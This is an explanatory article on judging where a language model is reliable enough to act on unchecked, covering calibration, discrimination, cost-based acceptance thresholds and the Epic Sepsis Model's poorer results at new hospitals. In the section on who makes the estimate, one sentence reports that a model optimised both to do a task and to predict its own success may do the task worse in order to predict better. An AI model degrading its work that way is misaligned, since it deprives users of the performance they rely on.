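# How to Estimate in Advance Where an AI Model Is Reliable Enough to Delegate To

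## What it means to know a model's reliability before using it

People use large language models, which are programs that write text in response to written instructions, to summarise documents, answer questions, write software and sort correspondence. Developers and outside testers publish scores for each new model, usually the share of correct answers on a fixed set of questions (a benchmark). Someone who wants to delegate work to a model that scores well still needs to know which of their cases they can stop checking.

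Suppose a benefits office wants a language model to sort letters from claimants, sending appeals to the appeals team and changes of address to the records team. The office's *task population* is all the letters it will actually give the model, in the proportions in which they arrive, including illegible letters and letters that raise two matters. *Delegation* means acting on the model's output without a person checking it first. *Reliability* is how often, and how predictably, the output is acceptable on a stated task population. Without a stated population, the word has no definite meaning, because the same model may do well on one office's letters and badly on another's.

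A benchmark also has a population of tasks, but they are not the tasks the user plans to delegate. NIST, the US standards institute, makes a related distinction in AI 800-3 between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. According to NIST, the two can differ enough to matter. Claimants' letters may fall outside even that wider set. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict how a model behaves in real use.

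The definition of reliability includes "how predictably" because an average doesn't show when a model will fail. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, compare two imaginary driving systems. One always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night. The other makes fewer mistakes overall, but at random. They judge the first one safer because a person can take over at dusk. In a car with no driver, the system with fewer mistakes would presumably be safer. Predictability is also not useful on its own, since a model that always fails is perfectly predictable, as Pacchiardi and colleagues point out.

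### The average, the kind of case and the single case

The office can ask about error at three levels of detail, and the answers serve different decisions.

The average error rate is the share of all letters in the task population that the model sorts wrongly. The manager can use it to work out how many letters the model will missort in a month and whether the model is worth buying, but not to decide which letters to check. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates why with six imaginary self-driving systems. All six have the same expected performance of 62.5% over a range of roads and weather, so a passenger who knew only that figure could not tell them apart. For one system, nearly all the variation in performance comes from how winding the road is, and for another, it comes from fog. Explaining the variation takes both features for two more systems, and any pattern is hard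 to find in the last two.

The error rate on a kind of case is the share of cases the model gets wrong within a recognisable group, such as handwritten letters or letters in a second language. If the errors cluster in such a group, the office can delegate the rest and arrange a *hand-off* for that group, which means sending a case to a person or a stronger system instead of accepting the model's output. However, somebody has to think of the group first, and dividing the test cases into more groups leaves fewer in each.

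The chance of error on one case is the most useful figure and the hardest to define. Any particular answer is either right or wrong, so a "30% chance of error" on one letter has to mean roughly that the model fails on 30% of the letters that look the same in every respect the predictor takes into account. The figure therefore depends on the predictor as well as the model. A clerk who has noticed the model's trouble with handwriting can predict its errors better than one who knows only the average and must give every letter the same chance. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* accounts for this by defining unpredictability as the lowest prediction loss that a given family of predictors can reach on a given budget.

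Some of the uncertainty comes from the model itself, which may answer the same question differently on a second run. Researchers therefore need a rule for when to count a model as able to do a case. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, sample five answers to each question. They count an open-ended maths problem as within the model's ability if at least one answer is right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three are, because guesses are more likely to be right on multiple-choice questions. An office that runs the model once per letter and acts on the result needs the success rate of a single attempt, which neither threshold gives.

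### Before choosing a model, before the attempt, after the answer

What anyone can estimate also depends on when they try.

Before choosing a model, the office has evidence only about other cases: published results, the experience of other offices, and a trial on old letters whose correct destinations it knows. This evidence can help estimate the model's average error rate and, with enough old letters, its error rate for each kind of letter. It cannot determine the chance of error on a particular letter that has not yet arrived.

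After a letter arrives but before the model attempts it, a clerk can use the letter's length, its language, and whether it is a scan of handwriting to predict whether the model will succeed. So can an *assessor*, a separate model trained to predict whether another model will succeed on a given case. The model that would do the work can also make the prediction itself. Yang and colleagues train models to choose, before producing any answer, between solving a problem and passing it to a stronger system. Predicting at this point avoids running the model on cases where it can be expected to fail. Pacchiardi and colleagues see another advantage in ignoring the output, because a persuasive but wrong answer then cannot sway the assessor.

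After the model has answered, and before anyone acts, the answer itself can help show whether it is right. A *confidence score*, usually produced at this stage, is a number attached to an answer and meant to rise with the chance that the answer is right. It may come from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, from asking the model to rate its certainty, or from the agreement among several answers to the same question. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* notes that judging an output one has seen is easier than forecasting it, but cost, safety or privacy can rule out running the model first. If a letter contains medical details that may not leave the building, sending it to an outside model to get an estimate would already break that restriction.

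Work done at the later moments depends on work done earlier. A score of 0.9 on this morning's letter is useful only if somebody has already checked how often predictions with such scores are correct, using letters with known destinations.

### Ten answers and two scores

Suppose the model has sorted ten letters, seven correctly and three wrongly, and the office has two confidence scores for each answer. One score is the same for every letter, and the other varies.

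| Letter | Model's answer | Flat score | Varied score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 2 | right | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| 3 | right | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 5 | right | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 6 | right | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 7 | right | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| 8 | right | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.70 | 0.90 |

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The flat score is calibrated because it gives each of the ten answers a probability of 0.70, and seven of them are right. The varied score averages 0.945 for the same seven in ten, so it is badly overconfident.

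*Discrimination* is how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones (in medicine, patients who have the event from patients who do not). It is usually measured by the c-statistic, also called the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* explains this measure in terms of pairs. Pairing every right answer with every wrong one gives 7 × 3 = 21 pairs here, and the c-statistic is the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher score. The varied score orders 17 of the 21 correctly, for a c-statistic of 0.81. The four failures all involve letter 4, the confident mistake. The flat score ties on every pair, and a tie counts as half, so its c-statistic is 0.5, no better than chance.

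So the flat score is calibrated and the varied score is not, although only the varied score discriminates. Fixing one property may leave the other unchanged. Subtracting 0.245 from every varied score lowers the average to exactly 0.70, but letter 4 still scores higher than four letters that the model sorted correctly. Rabanser (2025) makes the general point in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that recalibration cannot fix errors in the order of the scores if it preserves that order.

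Single-number summaries can hide this. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. It is 0.21 for the flat score and 0.26 for the varied one. An office that chose by the Brier score alone would pick the flat score, which is useless for deciding which letters to check.

Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, distinguish four levels of calibration for predictions about patients, which apply equally well to letters. Mean calibration requires the average stated probability to match the overall rate. Weak calibration also requires that the scores be neither too extreme nor too close to the average. Moderate calibration requires each score to match the share of answers with that score that are right, so nine in ten answers scored 0.9 are right. Strong calibration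 requires the same match for every combination of features, which they call a utopian goal. A score can be moderately calibrated and still be wrong for each kind of case. The flat score passes the moderate test on these ten letters, but if letters 4, 9 and 10 were the only handwritten ones, the model would have got every typed letter right and every handwritten one wrong, and 0.70 would describe neither kind.

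### Accepting some answers and not others

The office will probably put a score to work by setting a threshold: accept the answer if the score reaches it, otherwise hand the letter to a clerk. Declining to give an answer on a case is *abstention*, whether the model itself replies that it cannot tell or the system around it withholds the answer. *Coverage* is the share of cases on which the office accepts the model's output. *Selective error* is the error rate among the accepted cases only. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) states the pair formally: coverage is the probability that a selector lets the answer through, and selective risk is the expected loss given that it does. With the varied score, four thresholds give these results:

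| Accept if score is at least | Letters accepted | Coverage | Wrong among accepted | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |
| 0.92 | 8 | 80% | 1 | 12.5% |
| 0.95 | 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 0.97 | 3 | 30% | 0 | 0% |

Overconfidence does no harm here, because the threshold uses only the order of the scores. That order is imperfect, though. When the office raises the threshold from 0.92 to 0.95, it loses three correct answers but still accepts the confident mistake. The 0% in the last row is based on three letters, far too few to establish a rate. With the flat score, any threshold accepts either all ten letters or none.

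Selective error and coverage each mean little without the other. A system can reach a very low selective error by answering almost nothing, so *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares methods at matched coverage. How low the selective error must be depends on how much harm a mistake would do compared with the effort of checking the answer.

### Why medicine has been here before

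We know the answers for the ten letters but not for next month's, so we have to use the rate counted on the ten as an estimate for next month's. Medical statisticians have long worked on this step, because researchers often build a clinical prediction model on one hospital's records and doctors at another hospital then apply it to patients who were not in them. Such a model estimates a patient's risk of some event from characteristics such as age, symptoms and blood pressure. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 300 of these models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the prognosis of covid-19.

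*Internal validation* tests a model on patients from the same population it was built on, for instance by holding some patients back. It mainly guards against a model that has fitted the quirks of its own data. *External validation* tests the finished model on cases from a different place or time. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, stress that refitting the model to the new data is not external validation. *Local validation* is external validation on the user's own cases, in the setting where they intend to use the model.

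Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Targeted validation* that a model is only ever "valid for" a named population and setting. In their example, Hospital A in Manchester uses a model to help diagnose heart attacks in emergency patients with chest pain, and needs to test it on a representative sample of its own patients. If Hospital B in London wants to use the same model, it needs a new test because its patients are different. A study in Australia would count as external validation for both hospitals but would offer little evidence for either. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) give three reasons to expect performance to vary: patients differ between places, measurements differ, and both change over time. They advise running a local validation before putting a model into use.

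Sperrin and colleagues disagree mildly, accepting that thorough internal validation can be enough when the data used to build the model already represent the intended patients. A language model's user can seldom rely on that exception, because the developer did not build the model on a sample of this office's letters. For the office, a benchmark result or another council's good experience is external evidence at best, and a trial on its own letters is local validation. Even that trial assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that the test letters and future letters could be swapped without changing the statistics, and a redesigned claim form could make that assumption false overnight. If the office cannot grade its own letters, it has to ask whether a result from elsewhere will carry over with adjustment, which is the subject of the theory of transportability.

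The vocabulary applies differently here than in medicine. A clinical model's main output is a probability, so its calibration is a property of the model itself. Here the language model mainly outputs a destination for a letter, and someone has to obtain and test any probability separately.

### Who makes the estimate

An individual user usually has only a few cases and no graded sample, so they predict informally at two of the three moments, by not asking the model for things it seems bad at and by discarding answers that look wrong. An organisation buying a system can do better. The benefits office has years of letters whose correct destinations its staff know, so it can test the system before signing a contract and look separately at the kinds of letter that worry it.

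An automated overseer is a program that decides which of a model's outputs a person sees. It judges cases one at a time and needs a score and a threshold for each decision. Its mistakes are also the least visible, because no one reviews the wrong answers it passes. Using the working model as its own overseer avoids the need for a second model, but *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* notes that a system optimised both to do a task and to predict its own success may do the task worse in order to predict better. Rabanser also warns that an operator can deliberately lower a model's confidence on the cases of a chosen group while overall accuracy stays high. In the benefits office, that group's letters would all end up in the slow queue, with uncertainty recorded as the reason.

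## Stating the task, the error that matters and the error rate that can be accepted

Before the benefits office measures anything, it has to decide what to measure and what result would be good enough. Sperrin and colleagues likewise want people who test clinical prediction models to write down when someone will make the prediction, for which patients and for what purpose, and only then look for data that match that use. They call this *targeted validation*. A model needs a new test for each new use, just as it does for each new hospital. For example, researchers built EuroSCORE to predict deaths in hospital after major heart surgery, and later studies had to examine whether it worked for other heart procedures.

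Researchers often begin with whatever data they have. A review of external validation studies of covid-19 models found 35 at high risk of bias because of their participants or data, which Sperrin and colleagues attributed to unsuitable datasets. The office could make the same mistake by testing on the old letters that are easiest to export, which might leave out everything that came by post. Its written statement should begin by specifying which letters are covered, for example every letter that reaches the post room or the shared inbox except those from solicitors, which a manager opens anyway. Excluding solicitors' letters from the test does no harm as long as the model never receives them in use either.

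Deciding what counts as correct takes more care. A letter may contain both an appeal and a new address, and two experienced clerks may send it to different teams. Somebody needs the authority to settle such cases, preferably before seeing the model's answers. That person may need more than the text to decide. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. Published tests can have faulty answer keys too. For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. The models scored markedly higher on the 26 clean tasks than on the full set.

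The statement also has to cover who would notice an error, how soon, whether they could undo it, and who would lose in the meantime. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) includes several of these points in its list of task characteristics, along with verifiability, which is how difficult and costly it is to check the result. The office must also write down what it would do without the model. Here, clerks would keep sorting by hand, at some cost and with some mistakes, and the model only has to do better than that.

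### Deriving the acceptance rule

Let *p* be the chance that the model's answer is wrong, *c* the cost of having a person check it, and *L* the loss from an error that nobody catches. If the office acts on the answer unchecked, it loses *L* with probability *p*, which averages *pL* per case. If a clerk checks the answer and always puts it right, the case costs *c* whatever the model did. Delegation is cheaper when *pL* < *c*, which gives the rule:

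*p* < *c*/*L*

Clerks make mistakes too. If a share *r* of the cases they check still end up wrong, checking costs *c* + *rL* on average. Delegation is then cheaper when *pL* < *c* + *rL*, or:

*p* < *c*/*L* + *r*

The condition *p* < *c*/*L* suits a clerk who sorts each letter afresh. A clerk who looks at the model's answer first may go along with it and miss a share *m* of its errors, which changes the condition to *p* < *c*/(*L*(1 − *m*)). The worse the reviewer, therefore, the higher the error rate the office should accept from the model. More careful checking lowers *m* but raises *c*. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this choice and assumes diminishing returns, since a quick look finds the obvious errors but finding the rest may take an independent recalculation or an expert's opinion.

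The rule leaves out the price of running the model, which is usually small beside the cost of errors. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, compared models on difficult maths problems. They found that, if speed did not matter, the more expensive "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, were better value once a mistake cost more than one cent.

### The office's figures

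The office receives 4,000 letters a month. Checking one takes clerk time worth 3, in any currency, and a wrong sorting costs 60 in forwarding, delay and complaints. The threshold is therefore 3/60, or 5%. Standard forms make up 40% of the letters, and the model missorts 2% of them. The other 60% are free-text letters, which claimants write in their own words, and the model missorts 12% of those. If clerks catch every error among the letters they check, the monthly costs are:

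| Policy | Letters checked | Uncaught errors | Cost of checks | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 4,000 | 0 | 12,000 | 0 | 12,000 |
| Delegate everything | 0 | 320 | 0 | 19,200 | 19,200 |
| Delegate forms only | 2,400 | 32 | 7,200 | 1,920 | 9,120 |

Checking where a letter should go means reading it, so the office would also spend roughly 12,000 on sorting without the model. Delegating everything would therefore be worse than not having the model, but delegating only the forms saves 2,880 a month.

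A manager who knew only the average error rate, 8%, would check everything and miss that saving. An average can also lead a manager to check too little. If 90% of the letters were forms, the average would be 3%, and the manager might delegate everything, including free-text letters, which have a 12% error rate.

### Chow's reject option

The rule is decades older than language models. In pattern recognition, letting a system decline to classify a case is called a *reject option*, and *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces its formal analysis to papers by Chow in 1957 and 1970. Under Chow's rule, the system rejects a case when the probability of its best guess falls below a threshold. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) relates this threshold to the ratio (*w*ᵣ − *w*꜀)/(*w*ₑ − *w*꜀), where *w*ᵣ is the cost of rejecting a case,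 *w*꜀ the cost of classifying it correctly and *w*ₑ the cost of misclassifying it. With costs of 3, 0 and 60, the ratio is again 5%, so the office should hand off any letter whose best guess is less than 95% likely to be right.

The same paper objects that the rule is optimal only for someone who knows the exact probabilities, which it calls impossible in practice. But *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if a rejection costs 0.2 times as much as an error, it is enough to know that an answer is more than 80% likely to be right, whether the exact figure is 88% or 96%. Likewise, the office only has to know whether a letter's chance of error is above or below 5%. This is hardest to judge for letters close to 5%, but misjudging those adds little cost. Delegating a letter with a 6% chance of error costs 3.60 on average instead of 3.

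Chow also showed how the benefit of rejecting more cases declines. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that when errors are plotted against rejections, the slope of the curve equals the threshold. At a 5% threshold, the next letters to be checked each have about a 5% chance of error. Checking another hundred would cost 300 and prevent about five errors, also worth 300. Checking a further hundred would cost the same but prevent fewer errors.

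Many organisations find it easier to set a maximum error rate than to put a price on a hand-off. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes this alternative, in which the system accepts as many cases as it can while keeping selective error below a target. Confusing this target with Chow's threshold is expensive. If the office treated its 5% threshold as a cap on the average error among accepted letters, it could delegate all the forms and about 685 free-text letters, because the forms would lower the average. Each of those free-text letters would cost 7.20 in expected errors to save a check costing 3, and the monthly total would rise back to about 12,000.

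Other organisations have too few reviewers to check everything, so they must decide what to check first. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) rank answers by multiplying the chance of error by its severity and by how easily a reviewer could correct it, then dividing by the cost of the review. They tested this on 720 answers, half of them deliberately wrong, with time to review 144. Their ranking gave the reviewer about 102 errors that could be corrected from the available evidence, compared with about 43 when ranking by risk alone. But it also left more severity-weighted error unreviewed, including every answer that overstated the scope of its evidence. The researchers assigned the severity and correctability values themselves, so the result mainly shows that prioritising easy corrections can leave serious errors unreviewed.

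Kalai and colleagues propose a version of Chow's rule for testing language models. Each question would come with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For the office's 95%, the penalty is 19 points. Ideally, they write, the penalty would reflect real harms, but those harms depend on the application and its users, so a test designer cannot set one penalty that suits everyone.

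### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical statisticians use the same trade-off to judge whether a prediction model is worth using. In *decision curve analysis*, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, the *threshold probability* is the lowest risk of disease at which a doctor would intervene. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. That is a threshold of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so the doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the formula for *net benefit*, where *n* is the number of patients and *t* is now the threshold probability:

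net benefit = (true positives / *n*) − (false positives / *n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

In a hypothetical study described by Vickers and colleagues, 10% of the men have high-grade cancer. A test detects 40% of the cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men, giving 4 true and 9 false positives per 100 men. At a 10% threshold, the test's net benefit is 4 − 9/9 = 3 per 100, equivalent to finding three cancers with no unnecessary biopsies. Biopsying everyone has a net benefit of 10 − 90/9 = 0. For a patient more worried about cancer, with a threshold of 5%, the test scores 3.5 and biopsying everyone scores 5.3, so biopsying everyone is better than using the test. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds and always includes the policies of intervening for everyone and for no one.

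In the office example, a wrongly sorted letter corresponds to cancer and a check to a biopsy. An unnecessary check wastes 3 and a necessary one saves 60 − 3 = 57. The odds are therefore 1 to 19, which is the same 5% threshold. Checking every letter has a net benefit of 0.032, and checking only the free-text letters has a net benefit of 0.044. When the usual practice is to intervene for everyone, Vickers and colleagues recommend expressing the gain as interventions avoided. Multiplying the difference in net benefit by 19 gives 0.24, equivalent to 24 fewer checks per 100 letters with no additional errors. Over 4,000 letters, that is 960 checks, worth the same 2,880 as before.

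Net benefit also takes calibration into account. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every predicted risk by ten, which leaves discrimination unchanged. A man with a 40% risk of cancer would then hear that his risk was 4% and decline the biopsy.

Nobody knows the costs exactly, but the best decision may be the same across a wide range of them. Delegating only the forms is the cheapest of the three policies for any threshold between 2% and 12%, which means any error cost from 25 to 150 if a check costs 3. Zellinger and Thomson recommend tabulating the best choice across a range of costs for this reason. To estimate the cost of an error in medical diagnosis, they multiply a malpractice payout of about $500,000 by the chance that an error leads to a claim, which they put at roughly 1 in 1,500. This gives $333, although they also describe their estimate as about $1,000. If a second opinion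 cost $10, those two estimates would give thresholds of 3% and 1%.

### Costs that resist the arithmetic

The office's figure of 60 is an average that could include rare disasters. Suppose 99 errors in 100 cost 10 each, and the hundredth, perhaps a missed appeal deadline that ends in an eviction, costs 5,010. The average is still 60. Delegating the forms produces about 32 errors a month, and there is about a 72% chance that none of them is severe. In a typical month, then, the office would lose around 320. It might conclude that an error costs only 10, raise its threshold to 30%, and delegate the free-text letters as well.

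Rabanser and colleagues keep severe failures out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%. They treat safety as a hard constraint and cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The office could likewise bar the model from handling letters that mention a court date, whatever its measured error rate on them.

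Errors also differ in whether they can be reversed. A clerk in the records team who finds a stray appeal can forward it, but nobody can take back a confidential email sent to the wrong claimant. The rule minimises the average loss over many cases, which does not help someone who cannot recover from a single loss. Tomašev and colleagues call for stricter controls on irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database or sending an external email, than on reversible ones, such as drafting an email or flagging a database entry. That distinction suggests that errors would be less harmful if the model only flagged claims for closure and a person closed them.

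Some losses fall on people who have no say in the decision. Zellinger and Thomson define the price of an error as what the organisation using the model would pay to avoid it, and their medical estimate counts only the cost of lawsuits, so it leaves out injured patients who never sue. If a sorting error costs the office 60 and the claimant another 100 in late payments, the full loss is 160 and the threshold falls to 1.9%. The office should then check even the forms.

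Interests can also differ within an organisation. In Huang and colleagues' illustrative figures, getting a task right rather than wrong is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution. The institution gives the worker's effort only 30% of the weight the worker does. Under the simple rule, these figures imply that the worker would tolerate an error rate about six times as high as the institution would. In their model, a slightly less able checker may stop checking altogether, even without bias or miscalculation. The institution can end up worse off even when the AI raises the success rate.

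### Reviewed and unattended use

Rabanser and colleagues recommend requiring more reliability from systems that have more autonomy. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when working alone. They note that programmers have widely adopted AI coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability, because a person reviews the output before it takes effect.

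The difference comes from what an error costs. Suppose the office also has the model draft replies to claimants. Writing a reply from scratch costs 20, and reading a draft costs 5. A clerk who rejects a bad draft writes a new reply, so a caught error costs 20. The drafts save money as long as 5 + 20*p* < 20, which allows an error rate *p* of up to 75%. If the office sent the drafts unread and each bad one cost 200, they would save money only as long as 200*p* < 20, a limit of 10%. But having a clerk read the drafts would be cheaper than sending them unread if more than about 2.8% were bad.

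The higher limit depends on the clerk catching the bad drafts. If the clerk misses one in ten of them, the limit falls from 75% to about 39%, because each missed draft costs 200. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that people rely more on AI advice for harder tasks, even where the AI is less accurate, and that checking weakens under time pressure. Before relying on review, the office could add some deliberately wrong drafts and count how many its clerks catch.

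## How clinical prediction models failed when moved to new hospitals

The benefits office's acceptance rule needs error rates, and the supplier is the easiest source. American hospitals were in a similar position with the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. Every 15 minutes, the model calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient, using vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the record. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

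Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic built and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, which means that if you pair a patient who developed sepsis with one who did not, the patient with sepsis should score higher roughly four times out of five.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays in the university's hospital system and found an AUROC of 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only 843 of the stays with alerts (12%) involved sepsis, compared with about 7% if alerts had been raised at random.

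Doctors had promptly given antibiotics to most of those 843 patients anyway. The model flagged 183 septic patients who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 stays with an alert. The other alerts took up staff time too. MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021) quotes a doctor who had a patient with lung disease whose breathlessness and rapid heart rate set off the warning two or three times a day.

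### Billing codes and antibiotic orders

Epic identified sepsis cases from hospital billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that the model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. But clinicians miss some cases, and hospitals bill differently. The Michigan team instead defined sepsis by clinical criteria closer to those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Medicare.

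The model's inputs caused a further problem, because they included antibiotic orders. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a score that rises after the order tells the doctor nothing new. This is an example of *label leakage*, in which signs of the outcome, or of somebody's suspicion of it, get into a model's inputs. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured its effect on 77,582 stays at Michigan. They calculated the results three times, each time discarding more of the later scores:

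| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before doctors ordered any test or treatment suggesting sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

About 5% of the stays involved sepsis, so the alerts in the last row were no better than random. The model, hospital and patients are the same in every row, so a supplier could truthfully report 0.87 for a model that gives doctors no early warning.

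Leakage can explain only part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47, because the model also has less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Predicting earlier may therefore account for about 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 fall, and leakage is a likely explanation for much of the rest.

### Epic's reply

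Epic objected that the Michigan researchers had tested a "hypothetical" configuration, with a low threshold and without the tuning that a hospital should do first. The complaint about the threshold is weak. According to Kamran and colleagues, Michigan's hospital operations committee had chosen the threshold of 6, and Epic itself recommended between 5 and 8. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed even more cases. It would not have changed the AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold.

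Tuning might not have changed the AUROC either. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version's coefficients as static. If they were, a hospital could change when the alerts fired, but presumably not how well the scores ranked its patients.

Epic argued more convincingly that the model was meant to find patients whom doctors might otherwise miss, and that it had found 183 of them. As with the benefits office, whether that justifies the alerts depends on the tradeoff, which here is whether finding one such patient is worth more to the hospital than the effort of 38 checks. It might well be if each check took a nurse a minute.

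The company also pointed to comparisons with older warning scores. Its director of nursing says in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning* that a Colorado health system had 19% fewer alerts with the Epic model than with an older score. The model could improve on what a hospital already had and still fall well short of 0.76.

Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, because the two sides had defined sepsis differently. Dutta and colleagues tested a later version of the model under three definitions, using 198,494 hospital visits in and around Boston and without showing clinicians the scores. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition common in research, and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. The number of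 sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. The AUROC therefore varied by 0.09 depending on the definition, even though the patients and scores were the same. A difference in definitions could plausibly explain a good part of the gap at Michigan, which was at least 0.13, but that explanation would not have helped a hospital that wanted to find patients who met the clinical criteria.

### Eleven results and the next hospital

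*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined Michigan's results with those from other sites, giving 11 sets of results on 922,754 encounters. The pooled AUROC was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). Individual results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so all of them fell below Epic's range, including those from outside Michigan.

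Patel and colleagues also report an *I*² of 99.7%. *I*² estimates the share of variation between results that comes from real differences between sites rather than chance. Most sites had tens of thousands of patients, so chance contributes very little, and *I*² would be close to 100% even if the differences were modest. The 99.7% therefore shows that the sites differ, but it doesn't measure the size of the differences.

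A hospital considering the model needs to know what it is likely to get itself. The confidence interval does not answer that question because it describes the average over hospitals. A *prediction interval* describes the range in which the result at one new site is likely to fall. A common formula is:

prediction interval = *m* ± *t* × √(τ² + *s*²)

Here *m* is the average result, τ is the standard deviation of the true results across sites, *s* is the standard error of the average, and *t* is a multiplier that depends on the number of sites (about 2.26 for eleven). The eleven AUROCs give *m* = 0.65, τ ≈ 0.063 and *s* ≈ 0.019. The interval is therefore 0.65 ± 0.15, or about 0.50 to 0.80, so the model might be useful at the next hospital or no better than chance.

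Testing at more hospitals would reduce *s* but not τ. Even with a thousand sites, the interval would run from about 0.53 to 0.77 if the hospitals varied as much as these did. The estimate is also rough, because nine of the results come from one group of hospitals and the other two from Michigan, over overlapping periods. Van Calster and colleagues also argue that good results at tens of varied sites would be reassuring but would not guarantee a good result at the next one.

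A supplier's figure can also be accurate on average. Patel and colleagues found a pooled AUROC of 0.79 for Epic's deterioration index, which predicts intensive care transfers and deaths on the ward, compared with 0.80 in Epic's own tests. But individual results ranged from 0.63 to 0.85.

Epic replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models and that its current sepsis model could be adapted to each site. It added that it already advised customers to validate models locally.

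### A better model with four different thresholds

Epic released version 2 of the sepsis model in 2022. The company switched to an ensemble of decision trees, adopted the Sepsis-3 definition and let each hospital retrain the model on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using it, while more than 100 still used the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 visits in four US health systems, which had all first tuned it to their own patients. To compare the systems, the researchers found the score threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each, then calculated the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged patients who develop sepsis.

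| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Other visits wrongly flagged | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Positive predictive value | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

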